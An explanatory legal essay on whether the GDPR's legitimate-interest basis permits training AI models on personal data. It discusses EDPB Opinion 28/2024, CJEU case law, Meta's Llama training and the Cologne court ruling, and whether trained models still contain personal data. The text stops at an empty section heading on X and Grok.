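# Can legitimate interest justify training AI on personal data under the GDPR?

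## What the GDPR requires before personal data can train an AI model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. An organisation may use such data only if it has one of the six lawful bases the GDPR lists. Most companies that train AI models on Europeans' data rely on the basis called legitimate interest, which does not require consent. The main official guidance on whether they may do so is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national data protection regulators (called supervisory authorities in the GDPR) agree common readings of the law. A pending amendment, the Digital Omnibus, would write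 legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR itself.

Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data are about, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, including scraping a web page, cleaning the text and training a model on it. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU when their processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union or monitoring their behaviour there, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

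### Why training sets contain personal data

Developers train language and image models on very large collections of examples, often taken from the web. People create web content, much of it is about people, and at that scale nobody checks each item by hand.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool for personal information. CommonPool is a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images whose curators drew on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022. The researchers downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million items, or 0.1% of the set. They used software to flag likely personal information in the captions and in any text visible in the images, then checked flagged items by eye.

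The sample contained credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. The researchers also searched for résumés by keyword and found 3,634 images they could download, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. They matched 168 of these documents to real people with a public online presence, on at least three details such as job title or graduation year. They estimate that the full set contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. They also found 142 items that linked a full name to a religion, a race or ethnicity, or a sexual orientation. CommonPool's curators had tried to protect people by blurring faces, but the researchers estimate that the blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces.

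These figures are probably too low, because the text searches focused on English and missed anything that did not match a pattern or keyword. Finding 168 items in 12.8 million is only about one in 76,000, but the GDPR sets no minimum quantity and does not exempt data that anyone can read online. It is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool itself, but CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier collection that the developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney used.

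### The six lawful bases

Article 6(1) of the GDPR allows personal data to be processed only if at least one of six legal bases applies: consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interest.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear act. A developer that scrapes the web can rarely get it, because it does not know who the people are and cannot contact them. People typically receive no notice of scraping, as Hong and colleagues point out, and may never learn who did it. Many pages also hold data about someone other than the uploader. Some of the résumés in the CommonPool dataset gave contact details for referees, and a job applicant cannot consent on a referee's behalf. People can also withdraw consent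 at any time, which is hard to honour once a model has been trained on their data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the other legal bases most fully in *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had challenged Facebook's practice of collecting data on what its users did on other websites and apps and linking those data to their accounts. The Court held that a company can rely on contract only where the processing is objectively indispensable to what it has promised the user. Personalised content did not appear to meet that standard, even on a social network. A developer that scrapes someone's blog has no contract with that person to rely on.

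Legal obligation, vital interests and public-interest tasks are no more promising as legal bases. The Court accepted legal obligation only where a law requires the processing, and it held that a business like Facebook could not, in principle, rely on the other two for this kind of data collection.

The remaining legal basis is legitimate interest. The EDPB stresses that the GDPR does not rank its six bases, so legitimate interest is not formally a last resort. But the Court has said that judges must interpret narrowly every basis that allows processing without consent.

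### Legitimate interest and the right to object

Article 6(1)(f) allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject has interests or fundamental rights and freedoms that require the protection of personal data and override those legitimate interests. This exception applies in particular where the data subject is a child. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks.

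Courts and regulators divide the provision into three conditions, and the controller must meet all of them. Together they form the three-step test:

1. The controller or a third party pursues a legitimate interest. It has to be lawful, clearly stated, and real as opposed to speculative.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest, meaning that the controller could not reasonably achieve it just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's rights. This goes together with data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use only the data its purpose requires.
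3. The data subjects' interests and rights do not override the interest. The answer depends on the circumstances, above all on what people could reasonably expect, how large the processing is and how it affects them.

The controller must prove that it passes the legitimate interest test. The EDPB expects it to make the assessment before processing starts and to put it in writing. In principle, a developer that cannot show that it passes the test has not established a lawful basis.

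When a controller relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 also gives people the right to object at any time, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop processing that person's data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The requirement for compelling grounds is stricter than the three-step test, where an ordinary legitimate interest can be enough.

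The EDPB asks regulators to check both whether the controller has such grounds and whether people can exercise the right in practice. This is difficult with scraped data, even for people who know where their data is. Hong and colleagues recount the case of someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's authors replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

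### Two rulings on commercial interests

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2024) that a commercial interest can be a legitimate interest. In 2018, the Dutch tennis federation, the KNLTB, sold its members' names and addresses to a sports retailer. It also sold these details, plus birth dates, telephone numbers and email addresses, to the country's largest provider of games of chance for a telephone campaign. The members had not consented to either sale. The Dutch data protection authority fined the federation €525,000. The authority argued that an interest is legitimate only if legislation recognises it as worth protecting, while the federation argued that any interest qualifies unless it is against the law.

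The Court agreed with the federation that an interest need not appear in any statute so long as it is lawful, and selling members' data to advertisers could qualify. But it observed that the federation could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their data passed on, which might have served its purpose equally well with less intrusion. The Court left the decision to the Amsterdam court, but told it to consider whether people who join a tennis club would expect such a sale, and whether the gambling promotions might expose them to addiction.

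Under the ask-first argument, a platform that trains on its own users' posts has to explain why it did not ask them, because it can contact them. A company that scrapes strangers' pages has a better excuse, which is odd because those strangers know even less about what is happening to their data. The argument is also in some tension with the idea that consent does not rank above legitimate interest.

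In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice of the European Union was much stricter. It held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, and that their interests override the operator's interest in funding itself that way. The scale of the processing also counted against Meta, because it covered potentially unlimited data and could make people feel continuously watched. The Court was more open to "product improvement", which is probably the closest of Meta's stated purposes to AI training. It accepted that a company may have a legitimate interest in improving its product, but doubted that this interest could prevail in Meta's case, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and the fact that they had no reason to expect it, particularly where the user is a child.

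The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The tennis judgment makes the first step of the test easy to pass, while the Facebook judgment shows how a company can fail the third. A profit motive therefore does not disqualify an AI developer, and the serious argument will be about necessity and balance. It is debatable how far the Facebook reasoning applies to AI training. Facebook was linking data to each user's account, partly to target that user with advertising, whereas a developer usually wants general patterns from everyone's text, not information about any particular author. That difference may help the developer in the balancing step, but the processing is still large in scale and unexpected by the people whose data is used.

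### Special category data

Article 9 forbids processing special category data unless one of its listed exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. Special category data include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. A developer that passes the three-step test has a lawful basis but still needs an Article 9 exception to process these data, a requirement the EDPB noted with reference to its earlier work on ChatGPT.

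The Court of Justice of the European Union read this ban broadly in the Facebook case. The ban applies whenever processing can reveal a protected fact about a user or anyone else, even if the information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it. The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, unless an exception applies.

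Web scraping looks very much like that kind of collection. Hong and colleagues found the 142 items linking names to religion, race or sexual orientation in 0.1% of CommonPool. On a literal reading, a general web scrape is unlawful unless exceptions cover all the sensitive data in it.

The most obvious candidate is the exception for data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". The Court interprets it strictly. The person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public, and what one person posts about another does not qualify. One CommonPool caption names a high-school student attending a queer event. The picture came from a news article for which the student had given an interview and supplied the photo. The student may or may not have made the fact public in the Court's sense, but a scraper cannot reliably tell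 that caption from one posted without the subject's knowledge. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add an exception for AI, which suggests that the existing exceptions fit badly.

### How the question reached the EDPB

Neither judgment dealt with a company that wanted to train a chatbot, and the national regulators had no common position on the matter. On 4 September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the EDPB for an opinion, some months after Meta had postponed a plan to train on its European users' posts. Article 64(2) of the GDPR lets any supervisory authority make such a request on a matter of general application. The DPC asked, in substance:

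1. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data?
2. How should a controller show that legitimate interest is an appropriate basis for developing a model, both with data from its own users and with data from elsewhere?
3. How should it show the same for processing that takes place in the model after training?
4. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, what does that mean for the lawfulness of using the model later?

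The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. On the first question, it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because anonymity depends on how likely it is that someone could obtain personal data from the model. On the second and third, it set out how regulators should apply the three-step test to a particular case, without approving or rejecting legitimate interest for AI in general. On the fourth, it worked through three scenarios, with different results.

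The opinion is guidance for regulators. They should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate, but each must still judge the facts of the case. The Board describes its considerations as general and not exhaustive, and following the opinion does not guarantee that a company complies with the GDPR. The opinion also does not bind the courts, which may read the GDPR differently.

The EDPB also did not analyse the rules on automated decisions, reusing data for a new purpose, impact assessments, data protection by design or, most importantly, Article 9. It told regulators to take into account the Court's rule on mixed datasets and the strict reading of "manifestly made public", but it did not explain how a developer working with scraped data could comply. A company could therefore follow all of the EDPB's guidance on legitimate interest and still hold a training set that Article 9 forbids.

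## How to apply the three-step test to a training run

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB explains how each step of the three-step test applies to AI. Most developers should pass the first step, which is to identify a legitimate interest. The second, necessity, is harder to show. Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts came closest to failing at the third step, the balance of interests.

### The interest and the need for the data

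The EDPB gives three examples of interests that may be legitimate: developing a chatbot to assist users, developing a system to detect fraud, and improving threat detection in an information system. The interest must also be lawful under other legislation, so a developer that infringes copyright or builds something the EU's AI Act bans may fail this step.

Stating the interest precisely is hard for developers of general-purpose models, who often do not know what customers will do with them. The EDPB still expects a developer to describe the type of model, its expected functions and what is already known about its use, such as whether the developer plans to sell it. An interest as vague as "innovation" also cannot be weighed against a particular harm to a particular group of people in the balancing step.

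At the second step, personal data are not necessary if a model trained without them could achieve the purpose. Otherwise, the developer has to justify how much personal data it uses. Technical safeguards that make people harder to identify can help the training run pass this step.

The necessity step depends heavily on how well an alternative to using personal data has to work. The EDPB refers to alternatives that achieve the purpose just as effectively, which is also the Court of Justice's usual wording. But in a footnote it quotes an adviser to the Court who argued in 2008 that an alternative need only perform adequately, even if it is less effective or convenient. Synthetic data (artificial examples generated by a computer) might produce an adequate chatbot but not an equally good one, so on the adviser's reading, much of today's training on personal data would be unnecessary.

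### The balance of interests

The balancing step is to weigh the developer's interest against people's control over their own data, their privacy and their freedom of expression. The EDPB worries that indiscriminate collection may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. Benefits to the data subjects also count, for example if a model gives them better access to healthcare.

The effect on people depends on the kind of data, the scale of the processing and its possible consequences. Financial and location data weigh heavily even though they are not special category data. Regulators may also consider whether the developer has tried to prevent misuse of the finished model, such as deepfakes or phishing.

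People's reasonable expectations depend on whether they know the data are online, whether they made the data public themselves, whether they had any relationship with the developer, which site the data came from and what privacy settings it offered. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself show that people could reasonably expect it.

If the balance seems to go against the developer, it can add mitigating measures, but these count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. For example, respecting the ordinary right to object doesn't count, but letting people opt out without giving a reason may.

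| Stage | Mitigating measures suggested by the EDPB in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Development | Pseudonymise data, so that tying them to a person takes separately kept information; replace real names and email addresses with fake ones; leave time between collection and training for people to exercise their rights; offer an unconditional opt-out; erase data on request even where the GDPR does not require it; let people report that a model has memorised their data; publish the collection criteria and datasets; run information campaigns |
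| Web scraping | Leave out publications that could put people at risk; leave out certain data categories and especially intrusive sites; respect robots.txt and similar files, which tell crawlers to stay away; limit collection by date; keep an opt-out list |
| Deployment | Filter personal data out of the model's answers; watermark its output; make it easier to have personal data erased from outputs; use techniques after training to remove or suppress personal data |

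The EDPB does not assign weights to these factors, so two regulators could follow its opinion faithfully and still disagree about the same training run, as two did for a few days in Meta's case.

### Scraped data

On 19 June 2025, France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, published recommendations on legitimate interest and on web scraping. According to Inside Privacy's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on Legitimate Interest as a Legal Basis*, the CNIL considers legitimate interest the legal basis AI developers are most likely to rely on.

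CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), the English version of its scraping guidance, says that scraping is not forbidden in itself but needs case-by-case analysis. Developers must take certain measures, respect people's reasonable expectations and add further safeguards to reduce the impact. The CNIL also warns that copyright or a website's terms may prohibit scraping that the GDPR would allow, and it has called for a dedicated law.

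The CNIL has penalised Kaspr for ignoring people's expectations. The company built a database of contact details from LinkedIn, including those of people who had restricted who could see them. Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* reports that the regulator found Kaspr had no lawful basis. Kaspr was not training a model, but the same reasoning should apply to a developer that collects data people have tried to hide.

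The most detailed guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), is still a draft. It is dated 7 July, and the EDPB took comments until 30 October. It applies to private organisations that scrape other people's websites, not to platforms that train on their own users' posts.

The EDPB wants developers to decide what data they need before they start scraping. They should filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions, and avoid sites used mainly by minors or whose owners object to scraping through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA. In 2024 the EDPB listed respect for robots.txt as a possible extra safeguard. The draft puts it under data minimisation, which is a legal duty. If the final version keeps this change, a developer that ignores robots.txt may fail the necessity step, while respecting it probably won't count further in a developer's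 favour in the balancing test.

The draft's examples are more useful than its general statements:

- If a freely accessible platform does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen, they can reasonably expect developers to scrape their posts.
- If the platform blocks scrapers and says it does not allow AI training, they cannot.
- A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no measures to protect the data or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest.
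- A developer of a text model will generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible content that people have manifestly made public, respects copyright, limits memorisation and problematic output, makes people's rights easy to exercise and names its sources.

The last example is less generous than it looks, because a scraper usually cannot tell who made a given fact public.

The EDPB also accepts that a developer need not always notify people individually. A public notice can be enough for 20-year-old forum posts without direct identifiers, written by thousands or millions of people, but not for a closed group of 5,000 people with known email addresses. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and that models cannot easily unlearn it, but complains that the requirements do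 not always reflect this. That criticism seems fair, because a duty to delete sensitive data as soon as someone identifies it does little when a model has already been trained on it.

### Meta's plan and the case against it

Meta told Ireland's DPC in March 2024 that it wanted to train its Llama models on European users' data, and later announced a start date of 26 June. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries. The law professor Pesch (2025) recounts in *AI hot mess* that noyb argued Meta's new privacy policy would let it use any public or non-public data and gave people no effective right to be forgotten, since an objection only stopped future use. Meta replied that it would use only public content and would not train Llama on content from minors. Meta postponed the plan after the DPC asked for a delay.

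Meta announced a revised plan on 14 April 2025. It would start training its AI on 27 May, using adults' public posts, photos and comments, and their interactions with the AI. It notified users in its apps and by email, and gave them about six weeks to object before training began. It said it would remove some identifying details, such as names and telephone numbers.

The DPC consulted the other regulators and recommended further changes, which led Meta to improve its objection form, among other things. It then let the training go ahead and told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards worked. The DPC decided not to intervene for the time being, but it did not formally find that the training was lawful.

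Hamburg's regulator wanted to stop Meta from training on data from people in Germany for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025).

On 12 May, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, North Rhine-Westphalia's consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta. It argued that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary, because Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify every data point, that the safeguards would not work in practice, and that the dataset would contain special category data without a valid exception. Meta answered that no alternative was equally suitable, since it needed local content to adapt its AI to regional customs, and that its safeguards reduced the intrusion enough.

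noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter two days later and said it was considering a class action. Its underlying objection is about whose interests come first. In noyb's *AI* (2026), an attack on a draft amendment to the GDPR, the group objects to putting AI companies' interest in profit above Europeans' fundamental rights.

Perhaps the best argument against Meta is the ask-first point from the tennis case. Meta emailed its users to explain how to object, so it could have asked for their consent. Meta could reply that consent would not be equally effective because far fewer people would agree. A weakness of this reply is that some of the extra data would come from people who would have refused if asked but never got round to objecting.

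### How the Cologne court applied the test

The court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025. These were interim proceedings, so Meta only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not.

On the first step, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in offering an assistant that answers questions, helps with tasks such as planning a holiday, and creates text, images and audio. The interest was not speculative, because Meta was about to start.

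According to the German news report *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, the court said on necessity that training undoubtedly needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. It found no sufficiently reliable alternative and refused to impose requirements that would be impossible to meet. Even the Hamburg regulator accepted necessity in principle, though it had doubts about details such as credit card numbers and number plates.

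The balancing step was closer. In Meta's favour, the posts were already public and search engines could find them. Against it, a model might memorise personal data, later deletion would be difficult, and a very large number of people would use the model. The court set aside later harms such as disinformation because it thought they were too hard to foresee and could be dealt with in separate legal action. The EDPB takes a broader approach, which lets regulators consider how a developer guards against misuse.

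The court then divided the data into three groups:

- For what users had posted about themselves since 26 June 2024, it held that they should have expected AI training, because Meta had announced it.
- For older posts, it found no such expectation, but it held that users could protect themselves by objecting or by making their posts non-public.
- For data about other people, it admitted that those people had no way to prevent the training. It still found the intrusion fairly minor, partly because a fact that appears only once is likely to get lost in the mass of training data.

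The court's reasoning is weakest for the third group. Someone whose friend posts about them cannot object through the friend's account, and nobody can object on behalf of a school or company page. The court's answer depends on a technical prediction about what models retain, which it could not test in a few days. Its treatment of older posts is easier to defend, but it relies heavily on the objection form, even for users who rarely log in.

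The court gave Meta's interest considerable weight, citing the AI Act's aim of making Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. It also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court reasoned that Meta was not combining data in this sense when it put partly de-identified Facebook and Instagram content into one dataset, because it was not linking the data of any particular user.

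### Special category data in the Cologne ruling

The court was certain that the dataset would contain special category data. Where users had published such data about themselves, it applied the exception for data that the person has manifestly made public, reasoning that an average user must know that anyone can see a public post. The exception could not cover what users had posted about others.

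For sensitive data, the Cologne court drew on *GC and Others*, a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines. A search engine cannot check every page in advance, so the ban on processing sensitive data applies to it only after a person asks it to remove a link. The Cologne judges thought untargeted AI training was similar. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, they held that the ban would need "activation" by a request from the person concerned. Otherwise, they said, nobody could train generative AI on large amounts of data in Europe, which lawmakers could not have wanted.

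This is probably the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine can remove a link when someone complains, but a developer cannot easily remove a fact from a trained model, as the court acknowledged. People also have to know that their data are in the training set before they can make a request. The argument from the AI Act proves little, because that law in principle does not change the GDPR, as the court also accepted.

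In its 2026 draft on scraping, the EDPB agrees that the search engine ruling can be relevant, but on stricter terms. The processing must resemble a search engine's, and the sensitive data must be incidental and hard to detect in advance. Without waiting for a request, the developer must also filter data before collection, delete sensitive items as soon as it identifies them and try to stop the model from revealing them.

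### After the ruling

The judgment is final on the injunction, as Loschelder (2025) notes, but it does not settle the law. The court made only a summary assessment, had no opportunity to refer questions to the Court of Justice, and said that a court hearing the full case would have to consider doing so.

Pesch is highly critical of the proceedings. She says the court relied on informal statements from a Meta manager and gave too much weight to a one-page DPC press release, issued the night before the hearing, that cited no GDPR provision. She also reports that the decision reversed the view the judges had expressed at the hearing. Her account of the hearing relies on two people who attended, one of whom was involved on the consumer organisation's side.

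Hamburg's regulator dropped its plan on 27 May, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position. Meta began training the same day. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training. The court refused on 12 August 2025 because the matter was not urgent enough (Moos, 2025), so its ruling gives no guidance on legitimate interest.

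The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has continued to work largely through discussions with companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, it said it had spent recent weeks engaging with several global technology companies about such tools and related model training. This approach can change a product before launch, but it does not produce a reasoned decision that other developers could follow or a court could review.

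### Analysis: changing one fact at a time

The results below are analysis, not rulings. Each changes one fact in Meta's 2025 plan.

Suppose Meta trained on private messages. The balance would probably tip against it, because people who write to a friend do not expect a company to train on the message, and the court relied heavily on the posts already being public. Necessity would also be harder to show, since public posts would be a less intrusive alternative. The exception for sensitive data that people have made public would not apply. According to Pesch, Meta says it does not use private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. A person's messages could therefore still be used if another participant shares them.

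Posts from children's accounts are again hardest to justify at the balancing step, because Article 6(1)(f) singles out children for protection. An opt-out is also a weaker safeguard for a 14-year-old, who may not understand what they would be objecting to. The Cologne court did consider children, because adults and schools post pictures of them, but it took Meta's exclusion of minors' accounts as given. Without that exclusion, Meta would have to make a much stronger case that it needs the data at all.

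If users had no usable way to object, Meta would breach Article 21 whatever the result of the three-step test. In the balancing step, the court's reasoning on posts from before 26 June 2024 would mostly fail. Using newer posts might still pass, because the court relied there on what users could expect. The court's conclusion on third parties would change least, because they already had no effective way to object.

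Suppose a company other than Meta scraped the same posts from Facebook. Its interest could be just as legitimate, but it could not easily notify the users, and Meta's objection form would not bind it. The Cologne court said that scraping would intrude considerably more, because Meta's safeguards would not apply. If the posts were visible only after login, or the site blocked scrapers, the company would go against both users' expectations and the EDPB's draft, and would probably fail the balancing step. If the site were open and warned its users about scraping, the company might pass, provided it limited what it collected and dealt with the sensitive data.

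## How to tell whether a trained model contains personal data, and what follows if training was unlawful

How much of the GDPR applies after training depends on whether the model contains personal data. If it does, storing, selling or running the model is processing that needs its own lawful basis, and people may be able to have their data erased from it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not govern the model itself, but it still applies to the training and to any personal data that users type into the finished product.

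### The EDPB's criterion for an anonymous model

A model stores what it learns in training as numbers, called parameters, and usually holds no separate record about anyone. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB says personal data may nevertheless remain "absorbed" in those numbers. A model cannot be anonymous if it is built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings or to answer questions about people in the training data.

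Any other model is anonymous only if it meets two conditions:

1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model itself, with little or no use of its query interface, is insignificant.
2. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

The likelihood must be insignificant for every data subject, so a low average is not enough. Inaccurate model output about a real person may also be personal data.

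Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use to identify people. This standard, which comes from the GDPR's recitals, covers the cost and time required, the technology available, what other information people may hold, and how the developer released the model. A model that only employees can reach may need less protection than one that anyone can download. Output filters may limit what people can extract through queries, but they don't stop someone who has the model's parameters.

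The developer has to supply the evidence, which falls into four groups:

- **Data selection:** which sources it chose or excluded, whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and how it filtered out irrelevant personal data.
- **Training method:** what it did to stop the model from learning examples by heart, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any one record.
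- **Testing:** who tested the model, when and how, against known attacks such as membership inference, which tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set.
- **Documentation:** impact assessments, advice from the data protection officer, the web addresses of sources, the ratio of training data to parameters, and the test results.

None of these is conclusive, and passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks tried. If a regulator is not convinced by the developer's records, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, without first extracting anyone's data.

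### Hamburg's argument that language models store no personal data

The Hamburg regulator's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024) argues that language models do not store personal data at all, a very different view from the one the EDPB adopted in its opinion five months later.

Its argument starts from how these models handle text. Software first splits the text into tokens, usually fragments of words, and converts them into numbers. For example, it splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model to capture which tokens tend to follow which others in a given context. The frequent appearance of "ller" after "Mü" is a fact about German, not about a woman called Mia Müller.

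The paper contrasts this with the identifiers in earlier Court of Justice cases, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which exist to point to a particular person or thing. It also rejects a comparison with encryption because no key restores the full training set. Denmark's regulator had reasoned similarly in 2023, when it likened a model to a statistical report.

Hamburg's data protection authority accepts that people have made some models reproduce training data, but doubts that this means the models contain personal data in the legal sense. The output might match the training text by coincidence. Attacks that extract training data also take expertise and money, and may be illegal under German law. The Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort.

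The point about tokens doesn't show that a model contains no personal data, because an ordinary text file also consists of numbers that mean nothing individually. The EDPB says that information can relate to a person however it is encoded. The test is whether someone can extract the information from the model. Hamburg is right that nobody can rebuild the whole training set, but the EDPB's criterion applies to any one person's data.

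The point about effort is stronger, though it has become less convincing over time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training text. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information. Hamburg replies that the $200 leaves out the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing outputs with nine terabytes of data. But the developer already has the training data, and the means available to it count too. Someone who recognises their own phone number in an answer can also confirm it without comparing the output with that data.

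Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, does not seem to share Hamburg's doubts. When it opened a consultation on AI models, it said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

### What measurements of memorisation show

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of various books different models could reproduce. They split each book into short passages and calculated how likely a model was to continue each one word for word for 50 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

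In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorise. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less about individual examples and relied more on general patterns.

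If the same rate held for Llama 3.1 70B, which is far larger than any model Morris and colleagues trained, the model could memorise about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so it could store less than 0.02 bits per token on average, too little for most of the text to be recoverable. This gives some support to the Cologne court's view, in Meta's case, that a fact appearing only once in the training data would probably be lost.

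The Harry Potter result shows that the average is a poor guide, because passages that appear on thousands of web pages can survive almost intact while nearly everything else disappears. Neither study counted personal data, but the same pattern probably holds for people, with a politician's biography much more likely to be recoverable than a single forum post. A rare record may still be recoverable if it is a short string, such as a phone number, because it takes up very little space.

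Hamburg's thesis is therefore hard to maintain as a general claim about language models. It may well be true that a particular model holds nothing recoverable about most of the people in its training set, but that would not make the model anonymous under the EDPB's criterion. The developer would have to prove the same for every data subject, which would be very difficult for a large general-purpose model and easier for a small model trained on carefully filtered data.

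### *EDPS v SRB* and companies that only receive a model

The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether a model is personal data, but its judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which concerned pseudonymised data, is relevant.

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, placed Banco Popular under a resolution scheme. The SRB later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they would have fared better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each commenter's name with a code that only the SRB could match to the name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

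The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. They remained personal for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal for a recipient like Deloitte if it had no means reasonably likely to identify the authors. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the data, not on Deloitte's. The Court set aside the lower court's ruling, which had favoured the SRB, and sent the case back.

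A company that merely downloads a model might therefore argue that the model is not personal data in its hands, even if it is in the developer's. This argument has some force if the company uses the model only to sort invoices behind a restricted interface. *Language models with and without personal data*, written by the law firm VISCHER before the judgment, takes a similar approach. It treats the prompt as the key to identification, so the test for each application is whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that would identify someone.

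The comparison with Deloitte is weaker for a public chatbot. Deloitte lacked a key that only the SRB held, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot about a person by name, and its answers may themselves contain names. The Court also recognised that data can become personal when a holder passes them to someone who can identify the people concerned. A company that offers a model to the public therefore cannot rely only on what its own staff would do with it. The Council has proposed a separate rule on pseudonymised data as part of the Digital Omnibus, but it is not yet law.

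### Three scenarios after unlawful training

If a developer trained a model without a lawful basis, the consequences depend on whether personal data remain in it and who uses it. The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios:

1. **The same controller keeps using a model that contains personal data.** If a regulator orders it to delete the data, it cannot go on processing them in the model. Without such an order, the regulator decides case by case whether training and use are separate activities and how far the first taints the second. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the use, the unlawful training counts in the three-step test, for example because people would not expect the later processing.
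2. **Another controller deploys a model that contains personal data.** That company must check, in proportion to the risk, whether the developer trained the model lawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. A developer's declaration under the AI Act that its system complies with data protection law helps, but does not settle the matter.
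3. **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it.** The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it. Any personal data collected during deployment need their own lawful basis.

Hamburg's regulator would treat nearly every language model as falling under the third scenario. In its view, only the developer is responsible for unlawful training, and a company that deploys the model can keep using it. The EDPB allows that result only after someone has shown that the model is anonymous.

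The second scenario is demanding for small companies. A business that rents access to a model usually cannot inspect the training data, and developers rarely disclose it in full. In practice, the business will probably check for published decisions against the developer, but very few exist.

In the third scenario, regulators can still act against the training itself. They can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or even the model. Any order must be proportionate, taking into account the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining. National law may go further, and the EDPB points to an Italian provision that bars the use of unlawfully processed data.

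### X and Grok in Ireland

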